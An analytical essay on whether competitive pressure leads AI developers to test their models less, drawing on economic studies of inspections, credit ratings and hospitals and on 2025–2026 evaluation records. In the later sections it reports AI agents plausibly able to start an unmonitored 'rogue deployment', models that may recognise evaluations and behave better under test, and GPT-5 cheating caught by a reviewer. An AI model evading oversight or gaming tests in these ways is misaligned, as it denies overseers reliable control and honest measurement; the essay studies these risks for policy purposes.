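The most that buyers can take from a firm is its future profits. In the worked example, with a price of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, those profits are worth 30, so the firm loses 30 whether its product does 30 or 3,000 in damage. Reputation is therefore limited in the same way as liability. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October 2026, which is an unusually large amount to lose, but a pandemic or a major attack on infrastructure could cost several times as much.

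Insurers can't currently close the gap. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes an exception for rare catastrophes, and that exception applies to reputation too. If a disaster happens once in fifty years, buyers have almost nothing to learn from until it is too late.

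People who don't buy from an AI company can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company describes the risks to investors at length but says little about the risks to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. That would make people more likely to learn of a danger, but it would not give them a way to penalize the company for it.

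The woman injured under the Cruise car was not a customer either, yet the company still faced serious consequences. A state agency could withdraw the permits it had issued, and there was video of the incident. A firm has to take harm to outsiders into account when the harm is visible and someone has the power to act on it. Harm to wrongly rejected job applicants usually meets neither condition.

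## Evidence from other industries on competition and standards

Governments have several times opened a market to competition, or changed how its firms charge, when someone was already measuring the quality of the firms' work. The effects on quality differ between industries, and sometimes between two studies of the same industry. Much of the difference comes from what customers wanted from the firms and how much of the work they could see.

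### Inspectors whose customers want to pass

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions systems for the state. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Most of these garages also do repairs, and a regular customer may spend thousands of dollars a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

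*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. It compared garages with more and fewer rivals within 0.2 miles, controlling for the area and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so each additional rival led garages to pass a little over 1% of the cars they would otherwise have failed.

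The comparison might have picked up some difference other than competition between streets with many garages and streets with one. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at garages that tested only their owners' fleets, such as those of city governments and utilities. These garages had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were close by. Rivals also had no measurable effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

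The most convincing evidence comes from a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before testing it, but the car's computer then reports some of its self-checks as incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, which made it harder to cheat on the newer ones. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and by practically nothing for the newer ones, so competition led garages to pass more cars only where the rules made cheating easier.

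Leniency rose with the number of rivals even though the state audited every garage at least once in 2010. That year it also revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, together affecting fewer than 2% of the garages.

New garages were in a precarious position, since 40% of them stopped testing within a year. Bennett and colleagues conclude that new garages led the race to the bottom, but the figures support this only for crowded areas. With no rivals, new garages passed about one car in a hundred fewer than established ones did. Each rival raised their pass rate about four times as much as it raised that of established garages, so new garages were more lenient only when they had five or more rivals, and the average garage had 1.6.

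Sweden's market has neither the fixed prices nor the repair business that might explain the problems in New York. Until July 2010, a state monopoly inspected Swedish cars for roadworthiness. The firms that replaced it set their own prices and are not allowed to sell repairs, parts or fuel. Parliament expected the change to lower prices and increase choice while keeping traffic safety standards high, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021).

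Habte (2018), in *Essays on competition and consumer choice*, reports a study with Håkan Holm of 22.5 million Swedish vehicle inspections up to August 2015. They compared each station with itself as rivals opened or closed around it. One more rival raised the pass rate by about 0.4 percentage points, and a second method, which used local population to predict the number of stations, gave nearly the same figure. The size of this effect is not comparable with New York's, which looks smaller, because the two studies define a local market so differently. The published version, *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022), reaches the same conclusion.

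The Swedish data are weaker than New York's in one respect, because they record each station's pass rate but nothing about the cars. If the owners of the worst cars switched to a newly opened station, the old station's pass rate would rise without any change in its standards. Pass rates were also 2.8 points higher in late summer than in winter, a larger difference than the one associated with six additional rivals. Leniency is still the most likely explanation for the higher pass rates at stations with more rivals. Those stations also kept longer hours, which customers wanted.

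### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors use ratings, but since the early 1970s borrowers, who want high ratings, have usually paid for them. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business for decades. Then a third agency, Fitch, expanded its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

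Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared the two older agencies' ratings across industries where Fitch grew at different rates. Between 1995 and 2006, a typical increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation, or 14 percentage points) went with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine with more controls. The figure was one in 17 for individual bonds.

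The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with a risky "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a safer one, compared with 2.2 times where its share was high. However, the comparison depends on only about 190 defaults, because about 1% of the yearly observations ended in default.

Becker and Milbourn's explanation, which follows Klein and Leffler's theory, is that competition reduced the future profits an agency could earn from a good reputation. They ruled out some alternative explanations by showing that Fitch did not grow faster in industries where borrowing was booming, and that other predictors of default worked as well as ever where Fitch's market share was high.

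Later studies of credit ratings had mixed results. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved industry conditions that could affect both. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which studied ratings of governments' debt from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. The finding that competition inflated ratings is therefore less certain than the finding about car inspections.

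Becker and Milbourn also mention two related markets where competition helped. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative when Standard & Poor's entered a field that A.M. Best had previously had to itself. Competition among equity analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, had good effects too. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and their forecasts can soon be checked against results, whereas a corporate bond may get its first rating 10 or 20 years before it is due for repayment.

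### English hospitals under two price systems

England has introduced competition between public hospitals twice, with opposite results. In 1991 the government separated the hospitals from the bodies that paid for care. Local health authorities and some family doctors received budgets to buy treatment for their patients. Hospitals competed for the contracts, and prices were negotiable. The buyers knew little about quality, since the government did not publish hospitals' death rates until 1999.

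Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, compared death rates after heart attacks at hospitals with many or few alternatives within reach. Hospitals facing more competition had higher death rates, after allowing for the health and wealth of the people nearby. The difference was small. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition raised the death rate by about a fifth of the usual variation between hospitals.

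This study compared different places at one time, and hospitals with many neighbours are mostly in poor inner cities, so poverty may have affected its results. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) addressed this problem by following hospitals from 1991 to 1999, while the government first promoted competition, then played it down and finally discouraged it. The version published in 2008 again reported more heart attack deaths under competition, but also shorter waiting times. Buyers could see how long patients waited but not how many died for want of better care, and hospitals seem to have shifted their effort towards shortening waits.

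The second reform took full effect in 2006. Patients could choose among at least five hospitals and look up information about them. Because the government set a fixed price for each treatment, a hospital could gain patients only by being better or more convenient. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010) used data from 162 hospitals to compare how outcomes changed between 2003 and 2007 in areas with many hospitals and in areas with few.

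Where hospital concentration was 10% lower, the death rate after heart attacks fell by about 2.5%. That is about one fewer death a year at the average hospital, which admitted 361 heart attack patients a year and had a death rate of 13.2%. Deaths from all causes fell by less. Patients went home slightly sooner, and costs did not rise. The same comparison for 2001 to 2003, before the reform, showed no effect, which makes it less likely that city hospitals were improving faster anyway. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) reports that, in the published version of the study, heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least.

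The link between competition and heart attack deaths is puzzling because people having a heart attack rarely choose their hospital. Gaynor and colleagues treat these deaths as a sign of a hospital's general quality, so competition for planned operations must have improved the whole hospital, perhaps through better management. A later survey of hospital staff did find better management where there was more competition. But infection rates and waiting times did not respond to the reform.

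The two English results are easier to reconcile than they look. Gaynor and colleagues' data also show more deaths where competition was stronger before 2006, and the relationship reversed afterwards. But the reform changed the price system, who chose the hospital and what information was available all at once, so nobody can tell from it how much each change contributed. American studies of hospitals with fixed prices mostly find that competition saves lives, though one from Los Angeles found the opposite.

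### Posted grades and thin profits

When buyers cannot see quality, a government can make firms display it. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post their hygiene grades where customers would see them. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. For years this was the standard example in favor of disclosure.

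The finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduced illness has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the records and found that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state before grading began. Illness fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The higher scores alone are weak evidence of better hygiene, because inspectors may hesitate to give a bad grade that the public will see.

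Airlines offer evidence on a different part of the race argument, the claim that competition leaves firms too poor to be careful. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially if they were among the smaller ones. Yet the industry's accident rate kept falling after Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978, while safety rules stayed in force and aircraft improved.

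### What separates the good results from the bad

The five episodes in which competition itself changed or varied are easiest to compare side by side:

| Market | Who chose the firm, and what they wanted | How well they could judge quality | Could firms cut prices? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | Car owners, who wanted a pass | Saw only pass or fail | No | More lenient |
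| Swedish car inspections | Car owners, who wanted a pass | Saw only pass or fail | Yes | Probably more lenient |
| Corporate credit ratings | Borrowers, who wanted a high rating | Took years to learn | To some extent | Less accurate, but disputed |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Public buyers, who wanted savings and good care | Poorly | Yes | Slightly more deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients and their doctors, who wanted good care | Better, though not fully | No | Fewer deaths |

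The most consistent difference between these cases is whether the person choosing the firm wanted a strict check. Car owners and borrowers did not, and nobody has shown that competition made their inspectors stricter. The customers of equity analysts want accuracy, and competition helped there. Insurance ratings fit this pattern less well, because an insurer presumably wants a flattering rating as much as any other company. Perhaps a second opinion helps more than a third or fourth, but that is a guess from a single case.

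Fixed prices can raise or lower standards, because they make firms compete on whatever customers notice. This was a passing inspection in New York and better care in England. Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts this effect of fixed prices. It also predicts that competition makes no difference to standards when prices are flexible, but that prediction fits the evidence less well, since pass rates at Swedish stations rose with competition even though the stations could change their prices.

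Whether quality could be observed mattered in England, where hospital managers improved waiting times while deaths went unobserved. The restaurant case is a reason not to expect too much from published grades, which help only if they measure the right thing and the graders have no incentive to be lenient.

Every market in the table had public rules, so having a public minimum cannot explain the pattern. New York's garages broke their rules, and competition stopped making things worse only when the test was hard to fake. A regulator choosing between inspecting the inspectors more often and using a test that leaves less to their judgement should probably try the test first.

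### How far this carries over to AI

These studies measure whether firms do a routine check less strictly when they have more rivals nearby. A garage gains nothing by testing a car before a nearby garage does, whereas an AI developer with a rival six weeks behind has to decide how long to keep testing. The studies are therefore evidence about what customers reward, but they can't show how strong the first-mover advantage is.

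It also assumes that someone other than the firm does the checking. Developers mostly test their own models, as if car owners filled in their own test certificates, so they have no need to look for a lenient evaluator, and the number of evaluators is irrelevant. Competition among outside evaluators may become important if a law requires an outside audit and lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, as in New York and in credit ratings. A public body could instead assign the auditor, or large customers could pay for the audit, which would be closer to the market for equity analysts.

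New York's other remedy, a test that mechanics could not easily manipulate, is harder to apply to AI. A fixed procedure would limit an auditor's discretion, but a developer could train its model to do well on it. Models that can tell a test from real use could also behave better when tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did until American regulators exposed the company in 2015. A test for AI would need strict scoring rules and questions that developers can't predict.

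Deployers fit the car-inspection pattern better. Someone who asks Nolla Health's AI for an acne cream wants a prescription, just as a driver wants to pass inspection. If several companies offered such a service, patients might move to the one that refused least often. A physician spot-checks Nolla's prescriptions, but New York's experience with audits suggests that such checks would not remove the pressure to approve requests. That pressure would matter far more for painkillers than for acne creams.

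Buyers of AI can judge some kinds of quality much faster than patients can judge a hospital. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in one conversation in 100,000 and holds ten million conversations a day. That makes 100 cases a day, about twice the number of heart attack deaths at an average English hospital in a year. The developer could count these cases, but no government publishes the totals as England's did for its hospitals. Each count also goes out of date quickly, because a developer may replace or alter a model within weeks, whereas Gaynor and colleagues had years to compare the same hospitals.

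Rare disasters would leave researchers with no cases to count. Suppose five developers each released two major models a year, and none ever caused a disaster. It would take 300 releases, or 30 years, before anyone could be 95% confident that the risk was below one in a hundred per release, even assuming that the risk stayed about the same throughout. Credit ratings are the closest match in the table because feedback is slow and defaults are rare, and economists who have studied thousands of companies still disagree about the ratings.

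On the day a model launches, buyers can compare its speed, price and benchmark scores with those of its rivals. These measures play the same role as waiting times did in English hospitals in the 1990s. A developer short of staff has the same reason to assign people to benchmarks instead of safety tests as hospital managers had to cut waiting lists first. Some validation avoids this problem, because a customer who relies on a model for accounting will notice if it gets sums wrong. Testing for harm to people other than the buyer and seller is most at risk of neglect.

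Price plays a different role in the two main parts of the AI market. Companies that buy AI can judge price more easily than quality, like the English buyers of the 1990s. The makers of free chatbots compete on what users notice, as garages did in New York. Competition will therefore tend to weaken safeguards that annoy users and strengthen those that prevent wrong answers users would spot.

Governments also set weaker minimum standards for AI developers than for firms in any market in the table. Laws such as the EU's AI Act impose a few duties, but otherwise a developer follows its own safety framework, which it can change. A New York garage could cheat on the state's test but could not change it. American airlines still had to follow federal safety rules when their profits fell, whereas a developer short of money is bound mostly by its own rules, which its own employees enforce.

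## Measuring whether AI firms validate less under pressure

A developer's decision to test less leaves few traces outside the company. Outsiders can see when a model comes out, what the developer publishes about it, which evaluators looked at it and what goes wrong afterwards. Anyone who wants to know whether validation is shrinking should collect at least five measures. Each of them can mislead in both directions:

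| Measure | What a cut would look like | What else could look the same | A cut it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from finished model to release | Fewer days | Faster, automated tests | Fewer tests in the same number of days |
| Days and depth of access for outside evaluators | Shorter or shallower access | Evaluators who already know the previous version | Generous access to the less dangerous parts |
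| Safety report on release day | A late or missing report | A trial release that the developer does not count | A punctual report with little testing behind it |
| Staff and computing power spent on testing | A smaller share of the total | Better tools | The same staff moved to benchmarks |
| Failures found after release | More failures | More users, or better monitoring | Failures that nobody looks for |

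### Testing time

The best-known account of an AI firm cutting its testing time is from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had days to test new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts can be true. For example, if tests that once took ten people eight weeks now run automatically in three days, the firm has cut its testing time by 95% without dropping any tests.

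Some checks can't be shortened this way. In a human uplift trial, untrained people attempt a dangerous task, some with the model's help and some without, and the trial lasts as long as they need. A firm that allows five days for testing can run every automated test and still not have time for the trial. Judging a shorter schedule therefore requires knowing which tests were left out, not just how many days the firm allowed.

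The 2026 figures on how often developers release models are better than those on how long they test each one. In June, Daily Sabah reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a model roughly every four to six weeks. Testing can take longer than that, because a developer can test several models at once. If it tests each model for 12 weeks and starts a new test every four weeks, it will have three models in testing at a time and can release one every four weeks.

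Frequent releases also complicate comparisons of testing time. A developer that releases two models a year and tests each for eight weeks does 16 weeks of testing a year. If it switches to ten smaller releases and tests each for two weeks, the yearly total rises to 20 weeks while testing per release falls by three quarters. Two weeks may be enough if each update changes little, but ten small updates can add up to a very different model that nobody has tested for as long as the old one.

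It is also unclear which dates should mark the start and end of validation. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a handful of trusted organisations in early April 2026. The public got a safeguarded successor in June. The time from finished model to release therefore differs by about two months depending on which release date is used. The first users probably did part of the testing between those dates.

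The delay between training and release is even harder to interpret for three later Anthropic models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training them in July, in August–September and in September–October 2026, and had released none of them by early November. The first had then been waiting for between 97 and 127 days, while Anthropic's own staff were using all three to build the next models. The dates don't show whether Anthropic held the models back out of caution, for lack of chips to serve them to customers, or to keep an advantage.

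Internal use has its own dangers. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, assessed the most capable internal models at four developers. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run on their own without people knowing. Testing that starts after employees have begun using a model comes too late for this risk, even if it ends before the public release. A better measure would be the time from the end of training to the day most employees get access, but only insiders know that date.

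### What outside evaluators could see

METR's work since 2025 gives the clearest record of how much access developers allow, and under what conditions:

- **OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025.** METR evaluated the model before release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two new sources of evidence: an AI system that read through GPT-5's reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the measured results could be misleading. The AI review caught many cases of the model cheating.
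- **Four developers, 16 February to 16 March 2026.** This was the pilot study of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the companies removed anything important to the conclusions beyond what the report itself points out.
- **Anthropic's assessment of misalignment, October 2026.** Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal report alone and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but removed nothing.
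- **The speed of Anthropic's research, 12 August to 29 October 2026.** METR received scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that it neither asked for nor got the chance to try those models itself.

Days of access are a useful measure of thoroughness only if the question, the type of access and the right to publish stay the same, and these changed with every engagement. The last of these engagements was the longest, at 78 days compared with 28 for the pilot. But METR's evaluators could use the companies' best models in the pilot, while in the longer study they worked from records. The two studies also asked different questions.

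Of the evaluations in this list, only the one of GPT-5 checked a model about to go on sale. The others examined a developer's operations over a period. That approach could matter more for models that are dangerous inside the company, but it does not show how long any product was tested.

The 2026 work on Anthropic shows how far a developer's public account can differ from its private one. Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models about twice a year. In the August edition, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was its own warning line. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything in its AI development, by the time AI lets it make two years' progress in one.

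Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

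The understatement does not mean that Anthropic skipped a test, since it had made the measurement and shown it to an outsider who was free to disagree. METR (2026) had also reviewed the February edition's section on the same subject, then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the public version. The episode casts doubt on using a firm's published safety reports to measure its validation, even when the firm is more open than most.

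More testing might not have settled the matter anyway. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores is that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. When estimates are this imprecise, a company can choose one that falls on the convenient side of its own threshold without lying.

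Competition did visibly affect METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in one way. The evaluators report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show rivals how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

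That argument has some force, but it also means that competition gives a firm a respectable reason to withhold information from buyers. Competition may lower the detection rate even if a developer tests as much as before.

### Tests that have stopped measuring

Evaluators can have plenty of time and still learn little if their test suite has too few hard tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would take a person 16 hours or more, and that Anthropic's Mythos was already at the upper end of what the suite can measure. If a model solves three of those five tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Evaluators would have to write more long tasks to narrow that range.

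According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer distinguish them. The company kept its risk rating at "low", but with less confidence than before.

Models that recognise tests are a harder problem than saturated tests, because saturation is visible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that Anthropic's models notice evaluations more often than the company believes. A developer could double its testing time and learn less than it did two years ago, even as every measure of effort in the table above improved.

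### Reports, budgets and failures

The easiest measure to check is whether a developer publishes a safety report on the day it releases a model, since both dates are public. But a developer can choose what to call a release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its model card, a summary of its testing, some weeks later. The measure also works less well for reports published on a fixed schedule. Anthropic's August edition, for example, covers the six months from February to July rather than the release of a particular model.

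Staff and computing power are the closest measures of the validation at issue in the race argument, because a hurried firm would save on them. They are also the hardest figures to get. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but for most firms outsiders cannot compare budgets. Headcounts would be hard to interpret even if firms published them, because AI tools may raise each employee's output. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR gives these polls little weight. Even if the true figure were only 2, a testing team could lose a third of its staff and still do a third more work than before.

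The number of failures found after release is a relevant measure of validation, since validation is meant to prevent them, but it also depends on how hard firms look for failures and whether they disclose them. Suppose one firm releases a model with 10 serious faults and later finds and discloses eight, while another releases a model with 20 and finds and discloses six. The second firm would have the better public record even though its model had more faults.

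Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for 11 months, and it revised an earlier risk rating for the worse. This validation failure occurred at the firm that graders rank highest. A firm that published nothing comparable to Anthropic's 186 pages could have had the same gap for longer without outsiders knowing.

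Counts of harm also grow with the number of users. The Future of Life Institute notes that wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbots have multiplied, but so have chatbot users. Telling whether products are getting worse would require the number of cases per million conversations, and only the companies know how many conversations there are.

### The spread between developers

If competition pushed every developer to the same low standard, their grades should be close together. The latest independent grading, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), shows large differences. Seven experts graded nine developers in July 2026 on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The maximum score is 4.3, for an A+, and the "risk assessment" column is the part closest to validation:

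| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

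The risk assessment grade covers what firms did to test their current flagship models, not what they promised. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, uplift trials, outside testing before release and rewards for people who report flaws. The institute ranks OpenAI first for its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers, although the top three firms all received a C+.

The three developers that compete most directly have the same grade for testing, and the large differences are between them and everyone else. Armstrong and colleagues' race model could explain this gap, because in it a team that knows it is behind takes more risk. But the lower-ranked firms are also mostly poorer, and less capable models may need fewer tests for dangerous capabilities. Mistral, which makes open models, told AFP that the index does not suit its approach. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also make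 open models. Making open models explains some differences in practice, but it is a weak excuse for testing less, since developers cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

The grades partly measure openness. The five firms that answered the institute's questionnaire (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) average 1.83, while the four that did not average 0.58. Firms that did not answer may have had little testing to report, but a firm that tests carefully and tells nobody would also get a poor grade. This makes little difference to buyers, who have no reason to trust a product more because of testing they can't see.

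Small gaps in the table mean little. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. If reviewers typically differed by half a point, the gap of 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind could easily be chance, while the gap of 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta probably would not be.

Of the eight developers graded in both this edition and the previous one, in winter 2025, four received lower grades, three received the same grade and only Meta's rose. The two editions are not quite comparable, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. The reviewers also marked firms down for weakening their pledges to pause development, which Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A firm's overall grade can therefore fall because of a changed pledge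 or a military contract, even if its testing has not changed.

The institute hopes that its index will create reputational pressure to counter competitive pressure. Meta improved its grade with a new safety framework that describes in more detail how it identifies risks. The index may have encouraged this, but five developers, including Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached, so Meta may only have been preparing for the law.

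### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medicine has better records of AI failures than the chatbot market does. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise most AI medical devices before sale, and it publishes both authorisations and recalls. Researchers matched the two in a 2025 JAMA Health Forum paper. Recalls clustered in the first year after authorisation, and most recalled devices had no clinical validation, meaning no published test on patients. Publicly traded companies accounted for a much larger share of the recalls than of the devices.

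All three findings fit the race argument, though each has another possible explanation. If that argument is right, makers hurry a device to market without testing it on patients, faults soon appear, and the firms with impatient shareholders do worst.

Early recalls may mean that a longer test would have caught the fault. They may also just happen because many hospitals first use a device in its first year, so a fault that was there from the start tends to show up then.

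The share of recalled devices that lacked clinical validation is informative only when compared with the share among devices that were not recalled. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 1,000 devices are recalled and 80 of those 100 were unvalidated. If 720 of the other 900 were also unvalidated, the recall rate is 10% with or without validation. If only 450 of the other 900 were unvalidated, the recall rate is about 15% without validation and 4% with it.

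Regulation also makes it hard to tell whether competition reduces validation. Most of these devices reach the market through a procedure that lets a maker show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A maker that skips the trial is following the rules and might have done so without any competitors. Because a maker that runs a trial anyway pays for it alone, the rule makes a race to the bottom possible, but the absence of trials does not prove that one took place.

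The finding on listed companies is the most relevant to whether firms are alike, since a stock market listing is a visible sign of a possibly shorter time horizon. But listed companies tend to be larger and to sell more units to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. They may also have better systems for collecting complaints. A fairer comparison would count recalls per unit in use, or follow the same company's devices before and after its listing. Following the same company would control for lasting differences between companies, though a firm may also change in other ways when it lists.

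### Isolating the effect of competition

If every measure showed that developers test less than they did in 2024, competition would be only one possible cause. Another is AI itself, which by METR's subjective estimate was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic as of October 2026. Faster research shortens the interval between models whether or not a rival exists. Rodriguez's worry that each generation "leaves less time to verify" safety would therefore also apply to a monopolist that chose to use each new model as soon as it was ready.

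Isolating the effect of competition requires a change in pressure that has nothing to do with the firm's own technology. A rival's surprise release comes close. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that reasoned much better than most people in the industry expected, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would bring some releases forward. His statement is unusually direct public evidence that competition affects timing, but it does not show whether OpenAI cut tests short or released models that it had already finished testing.

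A proper comparison would look at testing before and after the surprise, for models that compete with the rival's product and for models that do not. With invented numbers:

| Days of testing | Before the surprise | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding models, which compete with the rival's | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Speech models, which do not | 30 | 25 | −5 |

Testing of the coding models fell by 12 days, but five of those days probably reflect automation or something else that affected all the firm's models, so the estimated effect of competition is seven days. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and Gaynor and colleagues' study of English hospitals used the same logic.

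The method depends on the speech models being a good stand-in for what would have happened to the coding models without the rival's release. It would understate the effect if the firm took testers off speech to help finish the coding model, because testing would then fall for both kinds of model. It would also understate the effect if the firm heard rumours and began to hurry before the rival's release, which is plausible because staff in the industry often change employers.

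The small number of releases is also an obstacle. If testing time varies between releases by about 15 days for unrelated reasons, a researcher would need roughly 144 releases in each of the four cells, or 576 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of seven days. Five developers releasing ten models a year each would take more than 11 years to produce that many.

A study could use far fewer releases if developers wrote down their planned tests and dates before the surprise, so that a researcher could compare each model with its own plan. If this reduced the unexplained variation from 15 days to five, the study would need only 16 releases in each cell, or 64 in all, which is little more than a year's worth. Outside evaluators who work inside a developer, an arrangement Anthropic has promised and OpenAI's chief executive supports, could keep this record without publishing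 anything useful to rivals. They could also note which tests the firm dropped, which matters more than the number of days.

Even a perfect study of how developers react to surprise moves by rivals would miss the effect of constant pressure. A developer that always expects a rival to be six weeks behind will plan short tests from the start, so it will not need to cut them when the rival appears. Measuring this effect requires comparing firms or teams that race with others that do not.

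The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein made such a comparison in structural biology, where research teams compete to be first to publish the shape of a protein. A public database stores the finished structures along with dates and objective measures of their quality. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and scientists finished them faster but did lower-quality work. Promising proteins might be harder to study, so Hill and Stein also looked at groups that care less about publishing first because of how they are employed. The pattern was weaker among these groups, which suggests that the race caused a good part of it.

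AI has no obvious equivalent of these groups. A government or nonprofit laboratory that trained frontier models without needing to sell them would be one, and its testing schedule would help to show what commercial developers would do without competitive pressure. But the developers near the front all need customers or investors, and other developers differ from them in so many ways that differences in AI Safety Index scores cannot replace this comparison.

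For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics", defined as a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that, if current practices continue, it will lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures in place, they rated five risks above 10%, and competitive dynamics was not one of them. These are opinions about what competition will do, probably based on the same scattered evidence.

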